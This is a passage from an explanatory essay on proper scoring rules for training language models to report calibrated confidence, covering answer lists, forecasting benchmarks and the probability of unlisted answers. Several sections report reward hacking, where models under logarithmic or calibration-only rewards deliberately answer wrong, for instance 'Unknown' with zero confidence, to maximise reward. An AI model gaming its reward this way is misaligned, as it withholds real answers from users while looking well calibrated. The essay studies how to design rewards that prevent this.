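where rᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if not, mᵢ is the share of other samples that match it, and bars denote group averages. In the example, A gets 1.5, each B gets −0.58 and C gets 0.25. Training therefore makes the common wrong answer less likely and, for now, the rare one more likely. Unfinished responses all count as the same empty answer, so a model that often runs out of space gets a larger penalty for it.

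PSPO uses this reward for the first 80 percent of training. It then gradually restores the reward for agreement, which improves the accuracy of single answers but means the overall reward is no longer strictly proper.

Fan tested the method in simulations with five possible answers per problem and eight samples at a time. The table shows the simulation in which the model learned general habits ten times faster than the features that separate similar problems. The last column covers only problems whose right answer was initially in the minority. It gives the share of them in which that answer's probability fell below 1 percent.

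| Training | Single answer right | At least one of 16 right | Minority answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.9% | 86.6% | 21% |
| PSPO, first stage throughout | 72.3% | 97.8% | 0% |
| PSPO, both stages | 75.4% | 95.8% | 2% |

When sampling favoured the likelier answers, two-stage PSPO was slightly more accurate than GRPO (78.8 versus 78.1 percent). But it was slightly less accurate than GRPO in a simulation where the separating features were easy to learn. In a third simulation, with no such features to learn, two-stage PSPO lost 45 percent of the minority answers, and the final stage caused nearly all of that loss.

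These results support the mathematics but are weak evidence about large models, because Fan built the slow learning into the simulation. Tests on large models were still in progress in November 2026. PSPO also needs a reliable way to tell whether two answers are the same, and it can't reward a right answer that the model never produces.

Other ways of rewarding variety can make a model's answers too varied. Suppose a model can't tell the problems in a group apart, and three answers are right for 62.5, 12.5 and 25 percent of them. If the model is rewarded when at least one of four tries is right, it does best by giving those answers with probabilities of about 51, 16 and 33 percent, which are too even. Under the quadratic reward, it does best by matching the true percentages.

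### What an embedding can separate

Exact matching treats a paraphrase as a different answer. A grader could avoid this by using an embedding, which turns each text or token into a vector, usually so that similar meanings lie close together. But a score computed only from the vectors can't distinguish reports that produce the same vectors.

The problem is worst if the score uses only the average vector. Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, note that different token probabilities can then give the same prediction. Suppose four tokens lie at the corners of a square, and the first is right. In order around the square, one report gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. Both average to the centre of the square, so they have the same squared error, although the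 first gives the right token four times the probability. By contrast, half the quadratic penalty on the token probabilities is 0.27 for the first report and 0.57 for the second.

Jiang and colleagues therefore used the quadratic penalty on tokens to continue training models that generate text through such average vectors. On two standard collections of text, this gave better results than either squared error on the vectors or the logarithmic penalty, judged by how well another model could predict the generated text. That measure reflects the quality of the writing and does not test whether the probabilities are honest.

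The energy score compares whole distributions of vectors, not just their averages, so it gives the two reports on the square different penalties. For distributions with a finite average distance, it is strictly proper over texts exactly when different texts always have different vectors. Even then, the incentive to report honestly can be very small. Suppose "The bridge is safe" is true, and an embedding places "The bridge is not safe" at a distance of 0.1 from it and the paraphrase "You can cross the bridge safely" at 0.3. A model that puts all its probability on the false sentence gets a penalty of 0.1, while one that puts it all on the paraphrase gets 0.3.

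The grader can reduce this risk by merging answers that mean the same thing and adding a quadratic score on the merged answers. Every false report about those answers then has positive regret under the combined rule, provided the grader never merges a sentence with its negation.

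## Rewarding a single answer with a stated confidence

A language model can give one answer and state the probability that the answer is correct, instead of reporting a distribution over all texts. Researchers call this probability the model's confidence. A grader decides whether the answer is correct, and the score depends only on that verdict and the stated confidence.

Rewarding a single answer with a stated confidence replaces the infinite outcome space with one yes-or-no event: whether the answer is correct. Squared error on one event is strictly proper for both finitely and countably additive beliefs, so the earlier impossibility results do not apply here. But the model chooses which event is scored when it chooses its answer, and each answer has its own chance of being correct. The model may therefore get its best expected score by giving a bad answer and reporting its confidence in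 that answer honestly.

### Correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, pay the model 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the squared error of its confidence. With a stated confidence of q, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and an incorrect one earns −q². If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

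The term (q − p)² is the regret, which is zero only if the stated confidence is honest. An honest model's expected reward is therefore p². Since p² increases with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

For example, suppose one answer has a 70 percent chance of being correct and another has a 20 percent chance. If the model states its confidence honestly, it earns 0.49 on average with the first answer and 0.04 with the second. Claiming 90 percent confidence in the first answer lowers the average reward to 0.45. The model could also avoid any squared error by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, but it would then earn 0.

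But the incentive to find a better answer is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent adds only 0.0003 to the expected reward, compared with 0.01 if only correctness counts. A designer can fix this by giving more points for correctness. With 2 points for a correct answer, the expected reward for honest reporting is p + p², and the same improvement adds 0.0103.

### How the logarithmic rule can reward deliberate errors

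Now suppose the designer replaces the squared error with the logarithmic penalty. A correct answer earns 1 + ln q and an incorrect one earns ln(1 − q), so an honest model expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

If the best available answer has a 20 percent chance of being correct and the model states that confidence, it scores 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61 when it is right and ln 0.8 = −0.22 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.30. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, scores ln 1 = 0, so the model scores higher by deliberately answering incorrectly.

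| Chance that the answer is correct | Honest reward, quadratic | Honest reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The honest logarithmic reward is lowest at p = 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, and stays below zero until p reaches about 0.65. The model therefore gets a higher reward by deliberately answering wrong on every question where its best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being correct.

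An open-ended question always has an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as a string of nonsense. Even if the grader didn't allow nonsense, some sensible answers would have almost no chance of being right, because infinitely many mutually exclusive answers can't all have probabilities above the same positive number.

When a question has only two options, the model may not gain by choosing the less likely one. If the options have probabilities p and 1 − p, honest confidence has the same expected logarithmic penalty for both, so the point for correctness makes the likelier option better. But if three options have probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the expected rewards with honest confidence are −0.19, −0.20 and −0.05, so the model does best by choosing the least likely one.

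### Which rewards are safe

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards can't be gamed in this way. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for an incorrect one. For smooth f and g, neither misstating confidence nor choosing a worse answer ever raises the expected reward exactly when

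- f′(q)/(1 − q) = −g′(q)/q, and this common value is never negative;
- f(q) is at least as large as g(q) as q approaches 0.

If the common value is always positive, honest confidence and a better answer are strictly better.

The first condition makes the rule proper. The second removes any incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose, as the tangent construction from the first section shows. With rewards instead of penalties, the dome becomes a bowl. The tangent at p has height g(p) at 0 and f(p) at 1, so the bowl's slope at p is f(p) − g(p). The slope of a bowl only increases from left to right, so if it is not negative near 0, it is not negative anywhere. Choosing an answer that is more likely to be correct therefore never lowers the expected reward for reporting confidence honestly.

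If the reward is a fixed bonus for a correct answer minus a proper penalty, this reduces to checking that the bonus is at least as large as the penalty for being right minus the penalty for being wrong, both taken at the lowest confidence the model can state.

| Penalty | Smallest safe payment for correctness |
|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 |
| Spherical | 1 |
| Logarithmic | None is large enough |
| Logarithmic, confidence between 1/202 and 201/202 | About 5.3 |

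Damani and colleagues proved that some finite reward for correctness makes any bounded proper rule safe. An unbounded rule can also be safe. In one hybrid that Tan and colleagues tested, a correct answer scores q and an incorrect one scores q + ln(1 − q). The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 1, but a correct answer always scores at least as much as an incorrect one with the same confidence. Only the penalty for being right with low confidence has to be limited.

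We can also build safe rewards from a simpler game in which the model either answers or abstains. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t, an incorrect one loses t, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being correct is p, its expected reward for answering is p − t, so it should answer when p is above t. We can then treat a stated confidence of q as a decision to answer at every threshold below q. Adding up the rewards over those thresholds gives q − q²/2 for a correct answer and −q²/2 for an incorrect one, which is half the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward comes from weighting the thresholds in some way, plus constants that either favour correct answers or are the same for correct and incorrect ones. The model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose, because a wrong answer never earns more than abstaining at any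 threshold.

Sometimes a designer wants the model to decline a question. Under the quadratic reward, giving t² for "I don't know" makes abstaining better exactly when the best answer's chance of being correct, p, is below t. Tan and colleagues suggest lowering the reward for correctness instead, but this moves the threshold further than they intend. If that reward is 1 − 2t, the expected total reward for giving the best answer with honest confidence is p² − 2tp. This stops falling at p = t but stays negative until p reaches 2t, so below 2t the model does better by giving a surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which scores 0.

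### What happened when models could game the reward

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic reward on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give the invalid answer −1. After training with the logarithmic reward, the model gave −1 with a confidence of 0 for nearly every question, which resulted in perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the quadratic reward, it made real predictions and was right 34.4 percent of the time.

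Tan and colleagues found the same behaviour on more realistic questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, a small language model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts. For each question, they randomly removed two of the supplied texts, which made some questions much harder. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training with different rewards.

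| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × logarithmic penalty | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| Squared error only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The results closely match the theory. With the squared error doubled, a model gains by answering wrongly on purpose when its chance of being right is below 50 percent. With the full logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 65 percent. Both rewards reduced accuracy, proportionally most on the hard questions, and the logarithmic one reduced it more. The smaller logarithmic penalty does not make deliberate errors worthwhile here because the lowest confidence the model could state was 1/202. Some of the models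 that gamed the reward gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Rewarding calibration alone is the worst case. Under the squared error, the expected reward for an honestly stated confidence p is −p(1 − p), so an answer that is certainly wrong earns the same reward as one that is certainly right, and is much easier to find. Accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of Tan and colleagues' question collections. Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse, even though they started from a model already trained for accuracy. They avoided it by applying the calibration reward only to the part of the response that analysed and stated the confidence, so that it did not affect the training of the answer. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0 percent.

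An incentive to answer wrongly on purpose doesn't always lead a model to do so. Damani and colleagues trained a larger model on their own version of HotpotQA and saw no sign of deliberate errors with the logarithmic reward. The model was right 59.5 percent of the time with that reward and 62.1 percent with the quadratic one. Tan and colleagues found only modest losses on one collection of mathematics problems but a complete collapse on another. A designer can't rely on a short trial to show that a reward is safe, especially since the losses may affect only hard questions and not show in the average.

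A safe reward also doesn't guarantee good training. On the mathematics collection where the unsafe rewards collapsed, training with the hybrid reward left accuracy on easy problems at 33 percent, compared with 53 percent when only correctness was rewarded.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, including both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. The model reasoned about the question, gave an answer, analysed what might be wrong with it and then stated its confidence. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness only and asked it for its confidence afterwards.

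They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average is called the expected calibration error, and lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
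| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. The separate confidence model did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from training confidence at all, rather than from using the combined reward. The combined reward is more practical because it needs only one model.

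But stated confidence can be well calibrated and still uninformative. A model that always gave its average accuracy, 62 percent, as its confidence would have an average squared error of about 0.24. The trained model's was 0.21, only slightly better. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence about 69 percent of the time.

On six unfamiliar tasks, including trivia, science and mathematics, the calibration error was still 0.21. That is about half the error after training for correctness alone, but far too large for a user who wants to take "80 percent" literally. On HotpotQA, the combined reward reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

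The reward improved calibration more than asking for an analysis of uncertainty did. When the correctness-only model was given the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained with the combined reward skipped the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its responses were less than half as long.

### Keeping the size of the reward

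Even a strictly proper reward can stop working if the training method rescales it. GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group of responses (see the previous section), and the standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a model gives the same answer twice, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.9, and answers of this kind are correct 70 percent of the time. The quadratic reward is higher on average for 0.7. But with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation turns the better reward into +1 and the worse into −1, however large the gap was. The confidence of 0.9 gets +1 when the answer is correct and −1 when it is wrong, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The honest confidence of 0.7 averages −0.4, so training makes the model overconfident.

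Damani and colleagues left out this division, as did Tan and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that the division also explains an earlier failure. Other researchers had tried to train one model to answer or abstain according to a threshold stated in the prompt, but the model ignored the threshold. A higher threshold should increase the penalty for errors. However, most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, and in such groups the division removes any difference in the size of the penalty.

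Without the division, and with other changes to keep training stable, He and colleagues got a 4-billion-parameter model to respond to the threshold. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the model declined from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the rest from about 68 to 81 percent. The threshold therefore gives the user some control, but at 0.9 the model's average accuracy was still below the 90 percent requested.

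### Which proper rule to use for forecasts

If the question fixes the event, the model doesn't choose an answer, so it can't deliberately give a wrong one. Any strictly proper rule then gives it an incentive to state its true confidence, and the remaining question is which rule trains the best forecaster.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five rules on yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions and tested it on another 965. They gave the model only news articles published before each forecast date.

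Two of the rules come from the Beta family, which uses a two-parameter formula to weight the thresholds between 0 and 1. Beta(1,1) weights all thresholds equally and gives half the quadratic penalty. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to those near one half.

| Training reward | Average squared error | Average logarithmic penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
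| None | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Quadratic | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 |

All five rules improved the forecasts, and the first four gave similar results. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because only 28.5 percent of the test events happened and the rule gives little incentive to get low probabilities right. If a forecaster believes an event has a 2 percent chance but reports 10 percent, the regret is about 0.000002 under Beta(8,8) and 0.0032 under Beta(1,1).

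A statistical model of the errors suggested that the quadratic reward produced forecasts with more relevant information, and the logarithmic reward produced forecasts with less random variation. If this holds elsewhere, the logarithmic reward suits users who act on a single forecast, and the quadratic reward suits those who average several. Turtel and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated training with these two rules three times, but the small differences in overall scores changed from run to run. They trained each of the other models only once, so the table gives no good reason to choose among the first four rules.

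### Training towards an estimate instead of the outcome

A yes-or-no outcome is a noisy measure of a probability, because an answer with a 70 percent chance of being correct is still either right or wrong. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) replaced the outcome with an estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct.

They first sampled several answers to each question and measured how widely these were spread in an embedding, using an entropy formula. They then used questions with known answers to convert the spread into a probability of error. Finally, they trained the model to state its uncertainty about a fixed answer, with a reward of

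1 − max(0.05, |u − v|),

where u is the stated probability of error and v is the estimate. Because the answer was already fixed, the model couldn't gain by answering badly.

After training on trivia questions, the model had a calibration error of 7.2 percent, compared with 15.7 percent when trained with a quadratic reward based on outcomes. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that the model had not trained on, the errors were 3.15 and 33.28 percent, respectively. The two methods were about equally good at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, so the advantage was mainly in calibration. Jenane and colleagues tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters.

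This reward is not a proper scoring rule for whether the answer is correct. The absolute difference causes no problem here because v is a known number for each question. If a 0-or-1 outcome replaced v, the reward would become the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. A more serious limitation is that the model gets the most reward by reporting the estimate, even when it has better information. If a model repeats the same false answer every time, the spread is small and the estimated probability of error is low. A model with information pointing to the mistake would lose reward by reporting a higher probability of error, whereas it would gain by doing so if the reward were based on the outcome.

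### What one answer leaves out

A single answer and its confidence don't show how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose two models diagnose pneumonia with 60 percent confidence. One gives the remaining 40 percent to tuberculosis, and the other spreads it over a hundred rarer conditions. A doctor should order different tests in the two cases, but the models submit the same report and receive the same reward whatever the patient has. Asking for several answers would reveal the difference but require a more complicated rule.

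The loss is greatest when no single answer is likely. If a model considers 1,000 answers equally likely, its honest report is any one of them with a confidence of 0.001, and its expected reward is one millionth. The model gains almost nothing by narrowing a million possibilities down to those 1,000, as with the quadratic rule on long lists of outcomes.

The reward also never compares the confidences a model gives to competing answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer could be correct, so the total should not exceed 1. On HotpotQA it was usually close to 1, but on unfamiliar tasks it was often higher. A total above 1 means that at least one confidence is too high, so the quadratic reward discourages it only indirectly. A user who sees only one response can't notice the contradiction.

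## Eliciting several answers and the probability of everything unlisted

A model can also name several answers, give each a probability and assign the remaining probability to "none of these". This takes far less work than giving a distribution over all texts, and when the top answer is pneumonia, it can show whether the main alternative is tuberculosis or a long tail of rare conditions. A list of K answers creates only K + 1 events to score, however many answers are possible. If someone else fixes the list, a strictly proper rule is therefore easy to write, even for beliefs that are only finitely additive. Usually, though, the model writes the list and so chooses which events the rule will score.

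### A list of three answers

Suppose a model names three diagnoses with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for everything else. When we apply the quadratic rule, we can score this remainder by treating "none of these" as a fourth outcome with its own squared error, or we can leave it unscored and treat any unlisted answer as if the model gave it probability 0. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) leaves it unscored when grading AI agents that forecast news events and may name up to five outcomes for each.

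| Right answer | Penalty, remainder scored | Penalty, remainder unscored |
|---|---|---|
| First (0.4) | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Second (0.3) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Third (0.1) | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| None of these (0.2) | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Honest expected penalty | 0.70 | 0.74 |

For a fixed list, the score is strictly proper whether or not it includes a term for the remainder. If the model moves 0.1 of probability from the remainder to the first diagnosis, its regret is 0.02 with that term and 0.01 without it.

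### When the model chooses the list

If the model picks the three answers itself and the grader also scores the remainder, the model can list three nonsense strings, give each probability 0 and give "none of these" probability 1. These probabilities are honest and the penalty is always 0, while the useful list has an expected penalty of 0.70. A strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities for the listed events, but when the model chooses the events, the rule also rewards choosing ones that are easy to predict.

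Leaving the remainder unscored removes this incentive. The nonsense list then gets a penalty of 1, because the right answer always has probability 0. More generally, the expected penalty for honest probabilities is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the listed answers, so the model does best by listing the K answers it considers most likely. Goel and colleagues prove strict propriety only for a fixed list, but the best choice of list also follows from their formula.

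This version is the ordinary quadratic rule for the whole outcome space, applied to a report that gives every unlisted answer probability 0. An honest list therefore has a lower expected score than the full distribution, and the difference is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers it omits. If the missing 0.2 belongs to a single answer, omitting it lowers the expected score by 0.04, and the model should have listed it instead of the answer with probability 0.1. If the 0.2 is spread evenly over a hundred answers, omitting them all lowers the expected score by only 0.0004.

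This also explains why Goel and colleagues tell their agents never to list "Other" or "Unknown". The grader never marks such an entry correct, so giving it a probability of 0.2 always adds 0.04 to the penalty.

A designer who wants to score the remainder can instead pay for including the right answer. Suppose the model earns c points if the right answer is on the list, minus the quadratic penalty with the remainder scored. Let s be the total probability of the listed answers. The honest expected reward is then

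cs − 1 + Σ p(a)² + (1 − s)²,

where the sum runs over the list. If the model replaces an answer of probability p with a slightly more likely one, this reward changes at a rate of c + 2p − 2(1 − s). The rate is lowest, at c − 2, when every listed answer is nonsense. So a payment of 2 is enough, and no smaller payment is always enough.

For example, suppose a model's three best answers each have a 10 percent chance of being correct. With a reward of 1, its expected score is 0.3 − 0.48 = −0.18 if it lists them honestly and 0 if it lists nonsense. With a reward of 2, the expected score for the honest list rises to 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12.

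### Paying for every correct answer

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, use a reward that also works when several answers can be correct at once. The model names K distinct answers, and its reward is the number of correct ones minus the average squared error of the K confidences. They do not prove that this rewards an honest list, but the calculation is short. An answer with probability p of being correct, reported honestly, adds

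p − p(1 − p)/K = (1 − 1/K)p + p²/K

to the expected reward. This increases with p, so the model should list the K answers most likely to be correct, and the squared error makes honest confidences best for whatever it lists. The three diagnoses above would earn 0.62 on average.

The points for correct answers are essential. If each correct answer earns c points instead of 1, an answer with a very small probability p of being correct adds about (c − 1/K)p, so the reward is safe exactly when c is at least 1/K. Puri and colleagues use c = 1 for three answers, which is three times the minimum.

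The answers also have to be distinct. Otherwise, a model that gives its best answer a 40 percent chance of being correct would get a higher expected reward by repeating it than by adding a different answer with a 30 percent chance. Puri and colleagues cancel the whole reward if two answers have the same text after standardisation. A grader that accepted synonyms as correct but didn't recognise them as duplicates would still reward the same answer twice.

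When several answers can be correct, the confidences no longer determine the probability of "none of these". Suppose two diagnoses each have a 50 percent chance. The chance that neither is present is 0 if exactly one is always present, 25 percent if they are independent, and 50 percent if they always occur together. Puri and colleagues assume independence when they check the calibration of such lists, but the reward gives the model no reason to report how its answers are related. A user who needs the probability of "none of these" has to ask for it separately.

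### Results on diagnosis, trivia and code

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to give three answers at a time on three datasets:

- DDXPlus describes a patient's symptoms and history, and several diagnoses can count as correct.
- Their version of HotPotQA removes one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, which still has only one correct answer.
- MBPP consists of short programming tasks, each of which many different programs can solve.

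For comparison, they trained the same model to give one answer with a confidence, using the single-answer reward from the previous section, and sampled it three times.

| Dataset | Training | Correct answers per set of three | Top answer correct | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| HotPotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
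| | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| MBPP | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
| | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

Training for three answers produced more correct answers on every dataset. It also took less than half the text, because the model reasoned once instead of three times. Asking for three answers without this training did not have the same effect. When the model trained to give single answers had to list three diagnoses, only 0.49 of them were correct on average.

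On DDXPlus, however, the top answer was right 12 percentage points less often, though it improved on the other two datasets. The reward may partly explain the drop, since it is the same wherever the correct answer appears in the list. A doctor who will act on only one diagnosis would do better with the single-answer model.

Calibration results were also mixed. For the top answer, calibration error stayed very low on DDXPlus (0.01, against 0.02 for the single-answer model) and fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on MBPP, but it rose from 0.13 to 0.31 on HotPotQA. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. The right answer was on the list less than 30 percent of the time, so an honest model would usually have left most of the probability for unlisted answers.

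The reward penalises this habit, but only slightly. Suppose the honest confidences add up to 0.27 and the model raises each by the same amount until they add up to 1. Each confidence is then too high by about 0.24, and the regret is the average squared difference, or 0.06.

When only one answer can be correct, a designer could strengthen the incentive by also subtracting a weighted squared error for "none of these". By the same reasoning as before, listing nonsense gives no advantage as long as the weight is at most 1 − 1/K, or 2/3 for three answers. At that weight, the regret in the example rises from 0.06 to about 0.41. Puri and colleagues did not test such a term, so its effect on the habit is unknown.

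### Estimating the remainder from past surprises

The remainder includes answers the model generated but left off because the list was too short, and answers it never generated. The model can add up the probabilities of the first kind. A grader can check whether "none of these" is correct, so a scoring rule can reward an honest probability for it, but the model can't use the rule to work out what that probability should be.

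One source of evidence is how often new answers have turned up before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before, which Good published in 1953 in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If a clinic has recorded 200 cases and 30 diagnoses appear only once, the estimated chance that the next patient has a diagnosis new to the clinic is 30/200, or 15 percent.

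To see why this works, take an answer with probability p. The chance that it appears exactly once in n independent observations is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is also the chance that the answer is missing from the first n − 1 observations and appears in the next. Summing over all answers shows that the estimate is right on average for a record of n − 1 observations. For the full record it is too high on average by less than 1/n, which is half a percentage point for the clinic. This holds even if there are infinitely many possible answers, and it doesn't require knowing what the unseen ones are.

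A scorer can use the method to fill in the probability of unlisted answers when a forecaster doesn't state it, and as a benchmark that forecasters should beat when they do. The method also applies to a model's own samples. If 4 answers appear exactly once among 20 samples, about 20 percent of the model's probability is on answers it has not yet produced. This estimate doesn't measure the chance that the right answer is one the model would never produce.

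The clinic's estimate covers diagnoses missing from its records, not those missing from a list of three. To check the probability left for unlisted answers, the scorer can compare the average stated remainder with how often the right answer was unlisted in the past. Both methods assume that new questions resemble old ones. A clinic's records are of little use for predicting diagnoses in the first month of an epidemic, and a question about an unprecedented political crisis may have no useful record at all.

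### When a new answer comes to mind

Economists and philosophers have asked instead how to revise probabilities after thinking of a new possibility. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities that already had some.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013) that when someone thinks of a new possibility, the old ones may lose probability to it, but the ratios between their probabilities should stay the same. Suppose a forecaster who gave three answers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 thinks of a fourth and gives it 0.2. The others then shrink to 0.4, 0.32 and 0.08. If the forecaster had set aside a remainder for unforeseen answers, the new answer could take its probability from there without changing the old ones. Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who expect there are possibilities they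 haven't thought of.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that this rule is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can change how we interpret the evidence for the old ones. Suppose a doctor favours pneumonia over bronchitis mainly because the patient has sharp chest pain. If the doctor then realises that a pulled muscle could explain the pain, they should lower the probability of pneumonia more than that of bronchitis.

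Neither side offers a number for the remainder, but their dispute matters when a grader adds an answer to the list after forecasters have reported. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the grader could calculate most of the revised report from the old one. If Steele and Stefánsson are right, the calculated report could misstate what forecasters believe, so the grader should ask for a new one. I find their objection convincing, and it is easy to ask a language model again.

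Goel and colleagues let agents revise their lists every day. One of their metrics averages an agent's daily scores over all the days a question is open, so an agent that lists the right answer early scores higher than one that lists it late.

A scorer can also encourage forecasters to look for new answers, but some rules do this more strongly than others. Suppose a forecaster replaces their third answer, which has a 1 percent chance of being correct, with a new one that has a 5 percent chance. If the remainder is unscored, the expected penalty falls by 0.0024. Under Puri and colleagues' reward, the gain is 0.027, more than ten times as much.

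### Forecasting systems with open answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found that a model often stopped guessing when the reward for unlikely guesses was too small. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, most with the name of a person or place as the answer, and trained Qwen3-8B to answer each with one guess and a probability. Their quadratic reward equals the single-answer reward from the previous section. It gives 0 for any answer with a confidence of 0 and, on average, 0.0025 for an honest guess with a 5 percent chance of being right. After training, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time.

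Adding an extra point for a correct answer raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525. With that change, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4 percent of the time. Its accuracy improved, and its quadratic score was just as good. On 302 later questions, the final model got a better quadratic score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

Chandak and colleagues' score assigns probability 0 to every answer except the one guess. They acknowledge that this is technically incorrect and that forecasters should ideally report all their guesses. Several of them then worked on FutureSim, in which agents list their answers. It tested agents on 330 questions about events between January and March 2026. The best agent used GPT-5.5, and its top answer was right 25 percent of the time. The open-weight agents did worse on the quadratic score than an agent that listed nothing, because they put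 too much probability on wrong answers.

A model can get better at finding the right answer without getting better at distributing probability. When GPT-5.5 forecast each question on its own, one day before the answer became known, its top answer was right 31.2 percent of the time instead of 24.8 percent. But its quadratic score did not improve significantly, which Goel and colleagues attribute to poorly distributed probabilities.

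Other systems supply the options, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose which answers to list. AlphaBet, introduced in *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), trains an agent to search the news and give a probability to every outcome on a complete list. It uses the quadratic rule to score forecasts of the same event made at several dates before the event is resolved. Training on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket lowered the average penalty of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, from 0.731 to 0.626 on later events and raised its accuracy from 41.6 to 50.5 percent.

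The test events came from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which uses the quadratic rule without adjusting for the number of options. A forecast that gives K options equal probability gets a penalty of 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two options and 0.9 for ten. Average penalties are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

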